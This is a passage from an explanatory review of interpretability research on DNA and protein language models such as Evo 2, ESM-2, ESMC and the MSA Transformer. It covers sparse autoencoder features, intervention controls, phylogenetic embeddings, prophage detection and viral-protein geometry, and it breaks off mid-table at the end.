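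Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features returned in either nearly every run or almost none. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides that region differently.

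These figures come from language models and may not hold for models of DNA, proteins or images. But training a second SAE is a simple way to check whether a feature, such as one for a bacterial group, is stable.

Showing that a feature is absent is harder. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that the same SAE settings left almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein structure predictor AlphaFold3. A dead feature is one that never activates. The main cause is that some activations in AlphaFold3 are large and nearly constant. If one activation is always about 1,000, a feature with a weight of −0.01 on it starts at −10. No input can then activate the feature if the other activations vary only by about 1. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of features dead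 at the start from 98% to under 5%. A concept can therefore be missing from a dictionary because of how the SAE was trained, which is one reason for caution about the missing "Brazil" feature in DINOv2.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change the feature's value and leave everything else alone. Stevens and colleagues do this in six steps:

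1. Encode the activations $x$ into feature values $f$, and decode these into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and keep it.
3. Change one feature value, for example to zero, to get $f'$.
4. Decode $f'$ into new activations $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back to get $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x'$ and compare the output with the output for $x$.

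Without the fifth step, the output could change just because the reconstruction is poor. With it, the errors cancel, and if $d_i$ is the decoder's direction for the changed feature $i$, then

$$x' = x + (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

The activations move along that one direction and in no other way.

The toy SAE with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows how adding back the reconstruction error changes the result of removing a feature. For $x$ = (4, 3), its feature values are (0, 0, 4.8), its reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84) and the error is (1.12, −0.84). Setting the third feature to zero changes the reconstruction to (0, 0), which erases the whole input. Adding the error back gives (1.12, −0.84), the part of the input that the feature did not account for.

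Stevens and colleagues applied the procedure to CLIP, using an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 11 of 12. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output to identify 200 bird species, and it was correct 79.9% of the time. In a photograph of a blue jay, they found a feature that responds to blue feathers. When they reduced this feature, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. The labels for the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the rest of the picture was largely unaffected.

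These results are good evidence that the classifiers' outputs depend on the features in those images. But the team chose the examples by hand, so we cannot infer from them how often such an edit works. The team also trained the classifiers itself. The blue jay result therefore shows that a bird classifier built on CLIP uses the feature, but not whether CLIP uses it to match images with captions, the task it was trained for.

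### What an intervention can still get wrong

A large enough change to the activations may alter the output whatever its direction, so researchers need to compare their chosen change with a random one of the same size. Lu and colleagues made this comparison in RumiFold. For each of five protein functions, they took the average memory of proteins with the function, subtracted the average of those without it, and added the difference to the memory of about 2,600 proteins that lacked the function. The model then listed RNA binding for 76% of the proteins given that direction, but ATP binding for 9%. Random directions never added the function.

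The edits were imprecise, though. Afterward, the model still listed only 14% to 57% of the functions it had previously listed for the proteins, compared with 84% to 89% after a random change. The directions evidently encoded more than the functions they were named after.

Removing a concept can mislead in the opposite way, because a model may use a feature even if removing it changes nothing. In 215 proteins, Lu and colleagues removed the part of the memory that lay along a function's direction, and the model still recognised the function 88% of the time. When they erased the whole memory and restored only that part, the model recognised the function in 19% of the proteins, compared with none when they restored a random direction instead. The direction therefore carries usable information, but the model can also reach the same answer in other ways.

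Edits can also produce activations that no real input would, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works. Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk. In one such experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the catalytic residues of 1,448 enzymes, and two neighbours on each side, with the amino acid alanine. The model stopped labelling 32% of them as catalytic, compared with 3% when random residues were changed. In the enzymes of moderate length, they then restored the original memory at the catalytic residues alone. This recovered 90% of the lost predictions, while restoring it at other residues recovered 3%. Testing both removal and restoration, each with a control, gives much stronger evidence than a single edit.

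An intervention can show that a feature affects a model's output without showing that the feature's name is accurate. The blue jay's label would also change if the feature stood for blue in general, or for a texture common in blue feathers. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would also have to edit the photograph, recolouring the feathers in one version and the background in another, and check which change affects the feature.

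## Species and ancestry in DNA models

Goodfire claimed in an August 2025 study that Evo 2 arranges species by descent, so that the distance between two species' embeddings reflects how far their lineages have diverged. This claim needs evidence beyond showing that species can be read from the model's activations, because a model could give each species an arbitrary code and still predict DNA well.

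### The species and the samples

Goodfire took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), a public catalogue that comes with a phylogenetic tree. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which is proportional to the number of mutations that separate them in 120 marker genes.

Biologists usually infer such trees by comparing very similar sequences, typically versions of the same gene. That would have made this study trivial. If two relatives supply nearly the same input, their activations will be nearly the same whatever the model has learned. Goodfire therefore sampled each genome independently:

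1. Draw random regions of 4,000 letters until they cover about 5% of the genome.
2. Run Evo 2 on each region and record the activations at layer 24 of 32.
3. Discard the first 2,000 letters of each region, so that every remaining position has at least 2,000 letters of context.
4. Average the remaining activations into one embedding for the species.

For a genome of 4 million letters, this means sampling about 50 regions and averaging across 100,000 positions. Even if two species shared all their genes, only about 5% of the DNA sampled from one would have its counterpart in the sample from the other, so direct matches between genes can contribute little. The averaging preserves features found throughout the genome, which include species identity but also something as simple as GC content.

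When Goodfire plotted the embeddings in two and three dimensions, species clustered by class, a broad taxonomic rank. The larger groups also split into orders and families.

### Distance along a curved surface

Goodfire compared the embeddings with the tree by measuring the angle between each pair of embeddings. This angle mostly increased with phylogenetic distance, but Goodfire suspected that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, or manifold. On such a surface, the straight-line distance between two points can be misleading, just as a straight tunnel between two cities is shorter than any route over the ground. The length of the shortest route along the surface is called the geodesic distance.

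Goodfire estimated the geodesic distance between species with a graph that links each species to its K nearest neighbours. The distance is the sum of the angles along the shortest path between two species. Suppose species A, B, C and D lie in that order along a curve that bends back on itself, with 20° between adjacent species but only 35° between A and D. If the graph links only adjacent species, the geodesic distance from A to D is 60°, the sum of three 20° steps.

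The graph has to connect all the species, which required a K of at least 27. A single isolated group can make K this large. In a tight cluster of 27 species, each has 26 close neighbours inside the cluster, so none links to a species outside it until K reaches 27.

Geodesic distance increased roughly linearly with branch length. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the study, gives Goodfire's correlation as 0.78. It also gives a rank correlation of 0.80 for the direct angles, so these angles already put pairs of species in nearly the right order. The two coefficients measure different things, but they give little reason to think the graph recovers much information about ancestry that the direct angles lack.

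The relationship was no longer linear at the largest distances, nearly all of which involve the order Mycoplasmatales. These bacteria have no cell walls, need sterols to grow, have very small genomes and use the standard stop codons differently. Goodfire suggests that the graph may not capture such an outlying group well. Alternatively, the embeddings may reflect the unusual composition of these bacteria's DNA more than their ancestry.

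Goodfire tentatively suggests that the whole pattern arises because close relatives require similar predictions, so training gives them similar embeddings and pushes distant species apart. If so, the embeddings could form a tree-like arrangement without the model representing descent separately.

### A flat map of the species

Researchers have found that a language model's embeddings of cities contain a flat subspace that works like a map, with directions for latitude and longitude. Other directions in the embeddings encode other facts about the cities, such as their languages. Goodfire looked for a similar map of species, where the angle between two points would match branch length without using a graph.

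It learned a matrix $W$ that reduces each embedding $x$ to a few coordinates $z$, and predicted the distance between species 1 and 2 from the angle between their coordinates:

$$z = W(x - b)$$

$$\hat{d}_{12} = \beta \arccos\left(\frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert\, \lVert z_2 \rVert}\right)$$

Here $b$ is an offset and $\beta$ converts angles into branch lengths. Training minimises

$$L = (\hat{d}_{12} - d_{12})^2 + \alpha \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x} = W^{+} z + b$$

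where $d_{12}$ is the true distance in the tree. With two coordinates, for example, suppose $z_1$ = (1, 0), $z_2$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\beta$ = 2. The angle is about 0.93 radians, so the predicted distance is about 1.85. If the true distance is 2, the first term of the loss is about 0.02.

The second term measures how well the coordinates can reproduce the original embedding. $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, the standard way to reverse a matrix that has no exact inverse. Goodfire needed this term to estimate how much of the variation between embeddings the map accounts for. A small weight $\alpha$ was enough, and its exact value made little difference.

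With ten coordinates, predicted and true distances had a correlation of 0.98, and the map accounted for about 70% of the variance between species averages. Activations at individual positions also vary with the local sequence, so ancestry may make up a much smaller share of what the layer encodes at any one letter.

The 0.98 figure is weak evidence because it comes from the same species used to fit the map. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 has 4,096 activations per layer, more than the number of species, so without the reconstruction term, a linear map could place the species almost anywhere.

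Goodfire therefore also tested the map on species left out of training. When these species were chosen at random, the map did about as well as in training. But they still had close relatives in the training set, so the map could do well by placing them near those relatives. In a harder test, Goodfire left out about 20 whole clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants), each with about 1% of the species, and the correlation was about 0.9. This is the study's best evidence that the map captures a general relationship between Evo 2's embeddings and ancestry.

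Goodfire suggests that the drop from 0.98 may occur because each clade has its own extra direction, which the map learns to ignore only if it is trained on that clade. Goodfire pictures the embeddings as a flat surface with ripples. The ripples might encode biological details of particular groups, or they might only help the model distinguish species that lie close together.

### Ancestry or genomic style

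Goodfire considers two signals that could produce these embeddings. One is memorised sequence, meaning strings of DNA that occur in only one species or group, which programs such as Kraken use to identify species. The other is a genomic "style", similar to an author's habits of wording. For example, several codons (three-letter DNA words) can stand for the same amino acid, and species differ in which ones they use most. Close relatives tend to have similar codon use, GC content and frequencies of four-letter strings.

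The preliminary evidence points to style. The main axis of variation in the flat map correlates with the frequencies of certain codons. Goodfire also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict positions on the map from how often each string of up to four letters occurs in the whole genome. There are only 340 such strings, but the predicted positions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual ones.

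Simple statistics thus account for roughly 80% of the variation on the map (0.9 squared is 0.81). The rest could come from longer patterns, memorised sequence, or noise, since each embedding covers only a twentieth of the genome. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 infers the species through in-context learning, an ability that Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) also attributes to the model.

In online discussion of the study, critics argued that this undermines the claim about ancestry. If evolution consisted only of single-letter changes, comparing genomes letter by letter would give distances that follow the tree, without a model. Random sampling prevents this comparison because the letters no longer line up, but it does not remove GC content or the frequencies of short strings, which also follow the tree to some extent. In a sample of this size, 100,000 positions, each four-letter string appears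 about 390 times on average, so the random error in its frequency is only about 5%.

This objection is largely right. Goodfire showed that short-string frequencies predict the map, but the most important comparison is between those frequencies and the tree. Researchers could fit the same ten-coordinate map directly to the 340 frequencies and test it on the same held-out clades. If it also reached 0.9, there would be no evidence that Evo 2 adds any information about ancestry beyond simple counts.

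An untrained copy of Evo 2 would be another useful control. *LAMBDA* trained linear probes to distinguish 8,000-letter pieces of bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. With Evo 2's embeddings, the probes reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.974, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means chance. With embeddings from a randomly initialised copy, they reached 0.704, so training helped but much of the signal was readable without it.

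*LAMBDA* also tests for reliance on GC content by shuffling the letters within each sequence, which preserves GC content and destroys everything else. Evo 2's score then fell to between 0.012 and 0.123, depending on sequence length. Researchers could similarly separate style from other signals in the ancestry study by shuffling each region in a way that preserves its four-letter counts and checking whether the embeddings still follow the tree.

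A genome's style, such as its codon use and GC content, depends on more than ancestry. Goodfire notes that codon use is adapted to rapid growth in some species and that DNA repair may affect GC content. Some distantly related species should therefore have similar styles, and some close relatives should have different ones. Such pairs provide another natural test, because style alone could not explain the result if Evo 2's embeddings placed them according to ancestry.

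Memorisation is harder to rule out with these species because GTDB's representative genomes were a major source of Evo 2's training data. The lineage tags added in the later phase of training may also have made differences between groups easier to learn. Brixi and colleagues describe a base version of each model from before that phase. Repeating the analysis on the base version would show whether the tags matter, and repeating it on bacteria discovered since training would test for memorisation.

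### Distances are not a tree

The critics' other objection concerns the measure of success. A phylogeny describes which lineages split from which, and a correlation between distances can be high even when this branching is wrong. Suppose A and B are the closest relatives among four species:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Distance between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
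| B and C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D and each of the others | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correlation across the six pairs is about 0.998, but a tree built from the embeddings would wrongly join A with C. Large distances between major groups dominate the correlation, so small errors among close relatives hardly affect it.

One critic therefore proposed building a tree from the embeddings and comparing its branching with the known tree, as researchers have done for protein models. The critic expected Evo 2 to do poorly, arguing that ancestry is a weak predictor of a genome's makeup except at very broad scales. Goodfire's plots show some grouping by order and family, but its correlations do not measure how accurately Evo 2 places close relatives.

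A defender of the study replied that its main finding is about geometry, namely that Evo 2 arranges species in a compact structure that researchers can detect. In the defender's view, this is some evidence that the model uses the structure, and it also helps researchers understand how such models organise features. The critics answered that it is weak evidence of use, because the structure would probably appear even if the model did not use it.

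They also argued that the map's low dimension is unremarkable, since projecting onto random directions partly preserves distances. With ten random directions, the typical error in a distance is about 22%. If the full embeddings follow the tree, a random map would follow it to some extent, though probably not well enough to reach a correlation of 0.98. Reporting the correlation for random maps would show how much the learned map adds.

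None of Goodfire's experiments on ancestry changed the activations, so they cannot show that Evo 2 uses the map. A direct test would move the activations from one species' position towards another's and check whether the model then predicts DNA with the second species' codon preferences. A random change of the same size would be the control. The best evidence that Evo 2 uses information about the organism is still that it recognizes the ciliate genetic code, which concerns one trait rather than the whole evolutionary tree.

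### A small reproduction

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* describes an attempt to repeat the study in four and a half days on a single graphics processor, during a training programme in October 2025. The team used 2,458 bacterial species from three portions of Evo 2's training data and excluded the lineage tags from the input. They followed the same steps, with the same layer and K, and found the same general pattern, but much weaker.

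| Measure compared with branch length | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct angle (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Ten-coordinate map, training species | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The write-up suggests several reasons for the gap, including that Goodfire may have selected its species more evenly across the tree and that a graph with K = 27 may work badly where species are sparse. Both figures in the last row come from training species. The write-up mistakenly says that Goodfire's 0.98 came from held-out clades, which would make the comparison unequal, but Goodfire's result for those clades was about 0.9.

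The 0.504 probably understates what the embeddings contain. With 4,096 activations and 2,458 species, a linear map should be able to fit the training distances much better than this, so the team may not have trained it well. But poor training cannot explain the result for direct angles, which involves no training.

Sampling may be part of the explanation. The write-up gives a coverage of 5% but also mentions five samples per genome. If each sample was a single region of 4,000 letters, the five would cover only 0.5% of a genome of 4 million letters. The averages would then be much noisier than Goodfire's.

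The reproduction therefore supports the claim that Evo 2's embeddings are related to ancestry, but not the reported strength of that relationship. Someone would have to repeat the analysis with Goodfire's own list of species to find out whether the choice of species explains the difference.

### What a list of features would miss

Goodfire found the map only because biologists already had an evolutionary tree to fit it to. SAEs can be used without a known tree, but Goodfire considers them poor at capturing manifolds, which may be due to how they work.

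Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can only add up positive amounts of fixed directions, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point of the circle, each active over part of it. It might therefore return three or more features that each respond to a few neighbouring days, and the list of features would not show that the days form a circle.

By the same reasoning, covering a ten-dimensional map takes at least 11 features. An SAE would probably use many more, each responding to one region of the map, such as a family of bacteria. Researchers could name these features one by one and still miss how the groups are related. To see those relationships, they would have to compare the features' directions or check which features tend to be active together.

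The SAE also works on one position at a time. The ancestry signal is clear after averaging over thousands of positions, but at any single position it may be small compared with signals about the local gene. An SAE that keeps only the strongest features could leave much of the ancestry signal in the reconstruction error. So if an SAE's dictionary had no "ancestry" feature, that would be no evidence against Goodfire's finding.

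### Features in the Evo 2 paper

Brixi and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter model, using a billion positions split evenly between prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and eukaryotes. The SAE expands 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, with 64 active per position on average. Goodfire, which worked on it with Arc Institute, chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection.

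To find a feature for a known concept, the team compared each feature's average activation on DNA with and without the concept, then examined the features with the largest differences. Besides the features for genes and RNA, they found features for the stretches between genes. In human DNA, they found features for exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the final RNA message, and for introns, the parts that cells cut out. The feature for coding DNA in humans also activates on bacterial genes, so it is not specific to one type of genome.

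The team also applied the exon and intron features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. The features matched the gene's known structure. However, the training data did include the African elephant's genome, so this shows only that the features also work on a close relative of a species Evo 2 was trained on.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives a more careful summary of these results than the preprint. The preprint's abstract says that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features", while the published abstract says that it "learns representations associated with biological features".

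### The prophage feature

The feature most relevant to the origin of DNA is number 19,746, which Brixi and colleagues associate with prophages. They searched 100 randomly chosen genomes for the feature that best separated prophages from the surrounding bacterial DNA, using labels from geNomad, a program that detects viral DNA. Because they picked the best of 32,768 features, feature 19,746 probably performs better on those genomes than it would on others.

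The feature is also active on prophages in the *E. coli* genome, including a degraded one called CPZ-55. The team examined three places outside geNomad's labelled regions where the feature was especially active, and found genes typical of prophages. The feature may therefore detect some prophages that geNomad misses.

Its response to CRISPR arrays allowed a more revealing test. A CRISPR array is a bacterium's record of past infections. It consists of short pieces of foreign DNA, often from phages, separated by copies of the same repeat. The feature fires on these pieces, called spacers. Evo 2 might have memorised the phage sequences they came from, or it might have learned that the DNA between CRISPR repeats tends to come from phages. To find out, the team edited one array in *E. coli* in three ways:

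- When they scrambled the spacers and left the repeats alone, the feature fired as before.
- When they replaced all the repeats with copies of one scrambled sequence, the feature stopped firing on the first two spacers only.
- When they replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence, the pattern of firing disappeared.

Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. The first edit supports the claim about memorisation, at least for this array, because a scrambled spacer matches no phage. For the same reason, the feature cannot be detecting phage origin in this array. It responds to the layout of the array, and it also fires after the last repeat.

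In the second edit, an invented repeat had the same effect once it had occurred a few times. This suggests that the repeats need not be real CRISPR sequences and that the feature responds to whatever lies between regularly spaced copies of a sequence. The result is consistent with an association between such layouts and phage DNA, but also with a feature that combines two separate patterns, one for prophages and one for arrays.

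The edits do not show what the feature responds to inside a prophage, so it might still rely on memorised genes there. Researchers could test this by inserting a phage unlike any in the training data into a bacterial genome, or by scrambling a prophage's genes while preserving the frequencies of its short DNA strings.

*LAMBDA*, which found the feature clean in some genomes and noisy in others, also measured how well it detects prophages. The test used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages and the same kind of smoothing and filtering as for the other models. The feature's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for the paper's own classifier, trained on Evo 2's embeddings with labelled examples, and 0.794 for geNomad.

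A single feature from an SAE trained without labels thus did almost as well as a classifier trained for the task. This is good evidence that the feature's association with prophages extends beyond the genomes in which Brixi and colleagues found it. *LAMBDA* offers two possible explanations for the feature's uneven performance. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread the prophage signal over several features, of which researchers have identified only one.

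## Species and ancestry in protein models

A single protein carries much less information about its species than a genome does. Evo 2 reads thousands of DNA letters at a time, and Goodfire averaged the model's activations over about 100,000 positions per species. ESM-2 and ESMC receive one protein, usually a few hundred residues long. If alanine makes up 9% of the residues in one species' proteins and 11% in another's, a protein of 300 residues has about 27 alanines on average in the first species and 33 in the second, but chance typically shifts the count by about 5. A guess at the species based on one protein's count would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. With 100 such proteins, the guess would almost never be wrong.

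Some protein models take an alignment as input instead of a single sequence. An alignment is a table of related proteins, with one sequence in each row and the residues at one site in each column. These models can compare related proteins directly, while a single-sequence model has to rely on what it learned in training about the proteins of different groups.

### Distances between aligned sequences

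The MSA (multiple sequence alignment) Transformer is a 100-million-parameter model trained to fill in hidden residues in 26 million alignments. Its developers gave it no information about species, function or phylogeny, according to Kumar, Alibutud and colleagues in *Transforming molecular evolutionary analyses with protein foundation models*. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads that combine information along a row of the alignment and 12 that do so within a column. A column head gives each pair of sequences a weight that determines how much the model draws on one when processing the other.

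Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, tested whether these weights reflect evolutionary distance. For each pair of sequences, they averaged each column head's weights over all sites, which gave 144 numbers $a_h$. They then fitted the formula

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{h=1}^{144} \beta_h a_h\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

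to the Hamming distance, the share of sites at which the two sequences differ. If they differ at 30 of 100 sites, the distance is 0.3, and the sum in brackets should be about −0.85.

The team fitted the formula separately for 15 protein families, using 70% of the sequences in each and testing on the rest. It explained more than 84% of the variance in test distances in every family, and the important heads were much the same across families. A single formula fitted to 12 families also worked on the other three, though less precisely; it explained a median of 60% of the variance across all 15. The results were far worse with a randomly initialised copy of the network.

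The alignment already contains the information needed to calculate Hamming distances, and training led the model to compute something close to them. This makes sense for a model that fills in hidden residues, because a close relative is usually the best guide to what is missing. Earlier work that Lupo and colleagues cite suggests that the model uses similarity in this way. If an alignment contains an exact copy of a sequence, the model fills in the hidden residues from the copy with very high confidence, and its predictions of the effects of mutations can get much worse.

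Hamming distance is also only a rough measure of ancestry. It counts a site that has changed twice as one difference, or as none if the second change reversed the first. Lupo and colleagues leave open whether deeper layers encode more detailed measures.

Shared ancestry can mislead methods that predict which residues touch in the folded protein. These methods look for pairs of sites whose residues are correlated, because touching residues tend to change together over evolution. But if an ancestor happened to acquire changes at two distant sites, all its descendants may carry both, and the sites will seem linked. To measure this effect, Lupo and colleagues generated artificial alignments from Potts models, which assign a strength to the link between each pair of sites. They treated the strongest links as contacts. Some alignments had independent sequences, and others followed an evolutionary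 tree. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Independent sequences | Sequences from a tree | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts model fitted to the alignment | 0.88 | 0.64 | 27% |
| MSA Transformer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 10% |

The Potts model did better than the MSA Transformer on independent sequences, as expected since a Potts model generated them, but shared ancestry reduced its accuracy much more. Lupo and colleagues conclude that the MSA Transformer separates the two signals, with contacts in its row attention and ancestry in its column attention. However, they did not switch off the column heads, so the experiment does not show that those heads protect the model from error.

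### Viral proteins and the nativeness axis

For models that receive one sequence, the best recent evidence about protein origin comes from viruses. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, studied 13 models from the ESM-2, ESMC and ESM3 families. The database behind the models' training data has about 119 groups of similar cellular proteins for every group of viral proteins.

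The team first measured how well each model predicts a protein. They hid 15% of the residues and calculated the perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct residue at position $i$. If that probability is always 50%, the perplexity is 2. If it is always 5%, as when guessing evenly among 20 amino acids, the perplexity is 20.

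Bigot and colleagues then averaged each protein's activations into an embedding and found the direction along which the embeddings vary most, which they call the nativeness axis. In the 600-million-parameter version of ESMC, this axis accounts for 73.1% of the variance and has a rank correlation of 0.961 with perplexity. Cellular proteins lie towards one end, shuffled and random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between.

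Including random sequences could have produced such an axis artificially, so the team repeated the analysis within each of ten groups of organisms and viruses. The main direction still correlated with perplexity (0.83 to 0.96), but it explained less of the variance (29% to 60%). They found a similar axis in ProGen2, which predicts the next residue, and in EvoDiff, a diffusion model.

Perplexity directly measures success at the training task, so a protein's position on the axis mainly reflects how well the model predicts it. The axis is therefore not a concept beyond the training task. Viral proteins are separated from other proteins partly because models predict them badly.

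Novelty alone does not seem to explain ESMC's high perplexity on proteins from human viruses. Cellular proteins added to the databases after ESMC's release had a median perplexity of 5.3, compared with 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for the viral proteins. But the training data probably included relatives of the new cellular proteins, so a lack of similar training examples could still explain the high viral perplexity. Perplexity also varies among cellular species, partly because databases cover some much better than others.

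Larger models predict proteins from some virus families much better than smaller models do, but barely improve on others. The share of human-virus proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% in the smallest ESMC to 17% in the largest. This share rose by roughly 60 percentage points each for papillomaviruses and retroviruses, while most proteins in the families that include influenza viruses and herpesviruses stayed above 5. Papillomaviruses and retroviruses make up 18% of the proteins, so these large gains account for nearly all of the overall increase. Bigot and colleagues suggest that retroviruses benefit because cellular genomes contain similar genes.

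But the pattern depends on the model. In ProGen2, the influenza family was one of the two that improved most, with the share of its proteins below a threshold set for that model rising from 13% to 82%. In EvoDiff, the gap between viral and cellular proteins widened with size.

### Viral origin beyond perplexity

A probe can detect viral origin even where perplexity predicts it poorly. Ofer and Linial had used protein language models to separate viral from human proteins in *Protein Language Models Expose Viral Immune Mimicry* (2025). Bigot and colleagues added controls for perplexity and simple sequence statistics. They trained linear probes to separate 5,203 proteins of human viruses from 5,197 cellular proteins of similar length, and kept similar sequences in the same set when dividing the data into training and test sets.

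The probes' AUC ranged from 0.967 to 0.997 across the 13 models. The best simple baseline, which used the frequencies of the 400 possible pairs of adjacent amino acids, reached 0.883. The number of inputs alone does not explain this difference, because the smallest ESM-2 has only 320 activations per residue, fewer than the baseline's 400 frequencies. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of cellular proteins, the probe on the largest ESMC found 96.7% of the viral proteins, while perplexity alone found 39.2%.

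The probes also worked on virus families absent from their training data, with a mean AUC above 0.96. Retroviruses were the hardest to identify, which fits their similarity to cellular genes. When the team compared viral proteins only with human ones, the AUC stayed at 0.95 or higher for every model except the smallest. However, this test included only 38 human proteins.

This is good evidence that the probes can detect viral origin from more than perplexity alone or pair frequencies alone. A baseline that combined the two might have come closer to the probes. An untrained copy of each model would also have been a useful comparison, especially because one version of ESM3 gave similar results even though its developers had removed viruses from its training data. That version cannot have learned about viruses from examples, but it may have learned general protein properties that also set viruses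 apart, or it may pass on differences already present in the input.

Viral origin is also not the same as ancestry, because the viruses in the study, which include every major type of viral genome, do not form a single branch of an evolutionary tree. They do share a way of life that requires particular proteins, such as those that form the shell of a virus. The probes may therefore detect a protein's function more than its origin. Comparing viral and cellular proteins with the same function, such as enzymes that copy DNA, would help separate the two.

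### Rebuilding a tree from embeddings

Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, set a harder test. They distinguish modelling evolution, which means estimating which residues are likely in a sequence, from reasoning about it, which means working out how a set of sequences is related. To test the second ability, they took sets of related proteins with published trees and followed four steps:

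1. Compute an embedding for each protein.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between each pair of embeddings.
3. Build a tree from these distances with neighbour joining, a standard algorithm.
4. Compare the branching with the published tree.

The comparison uses the normalised Robinson-Foulds distance. Each internal branch of a tree splits the proteins into two groups, and the distance is the share of splits, counted across both trees, that appear in only one tree. A distance of 0 means the trees have identical branching. For example, suppose the true tree of five proteins has one split that separates A and B from the rest and another that separates D and E from the rest. A predicted tree also separates A and B, but its other split separates C and D. Each tree has two splits, and one in each has no match, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

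The team used 1,533 trees from TreeBase, a collection of trees from published studies, and 9,586 gene family trees from TreeFam. They also clustered bacterial sequences and measured the clusters' homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains only one taxonomic group.

| Method | TreeBase (lower is better) | TreeFam (lower is better) | Species clusters (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and standard tree building | 0.65 | 0.32 | not given |
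| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 | not given |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ESMC, 600 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ProGen2, 6.4 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Phyla, 24 million parameters | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Phyla is the team's own model. These figures come from the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. An earlier version, *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, reported that Phyla led the next-best model by 13% on trees and 10% on clustering, while the later one reports 9% and 23%. The abstract's conclusion also narrowed, from saying that evolutionary reasoning does not emerge from large-scale sequence modelling to saying that it does not reliably emerge "under standard usage".

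The narrower wording fits the results better. On TreeBase, every standard model did worse than counting differences (Hamming distance). On TreeFam, most did better, but all were far behind the alignment method. The clustering scores are harder to interpret because there are no Hamming distance or alignment figures to compare them with. They also rise from class to species for every model, although close relatives should be harder to separate. This may be because finer groups produce smaller clusters, which are more likely to be homogeneous by chance.

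Unlike the other models, Phyla receives many unaligned sequences at once and trains on sets of four proteins. There are three ways to divide four proteins into two pairs, and the correct division is the one with the smallest total distance within pairs. Training rewards embeddings whose distances identify this division. The target distances came from counting matching positions in 3,321 alignments, so Phyla learned something close to the Hamming distances that Lupo and colleagues found in the MSA Transformer. Using distances from evolutionary trees as targets did not significantly improve results.

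When Ektefaie and colleagues trained the same architecture only to fill in hidden residues, its score on TreeFam worsened from 0.58 to 0.79. Its species clusters remained nearly as good, at 0.95, well above ESM-2's 0.75. Processing sequences together may therefore help a model group them by species without training on ancestry, though this model and ESM-2 also differ in size and data. Recovering the branching seems to depend more on the training objective.

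Neighbour joining builds the trees for every model in this test, including Phyla, so the test measures whether straight-line distances between embeddings follow ancestry. A model could encode ancestry and still fail. The nativeness axis may be one reason. If the largest differences between embeddings reflect how well the model predicts each protein, two distant relatives that are equally easy to predict may seem close. Researchers could check this by removing that axis before measuring distances, or by learning a map like the one Goodfire fitted to Evo 2. Retraining alone may not be enough, since fine-tuning ESM-2 on Phyla's objective brought no meaningful gain.

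### What the ESMC feature labels leave out

A list of SAE features might seem a simpler way to find out whether a protein model encodes species. ESMC's 16,384 labelled features make up the most detailed public inventory, and Biohub presents it as part of a "world model of protein biology". Each feature has a written description and one of 14 categories. Hu and colleagues name 11 of these:

| Features | Category |
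|---|---|
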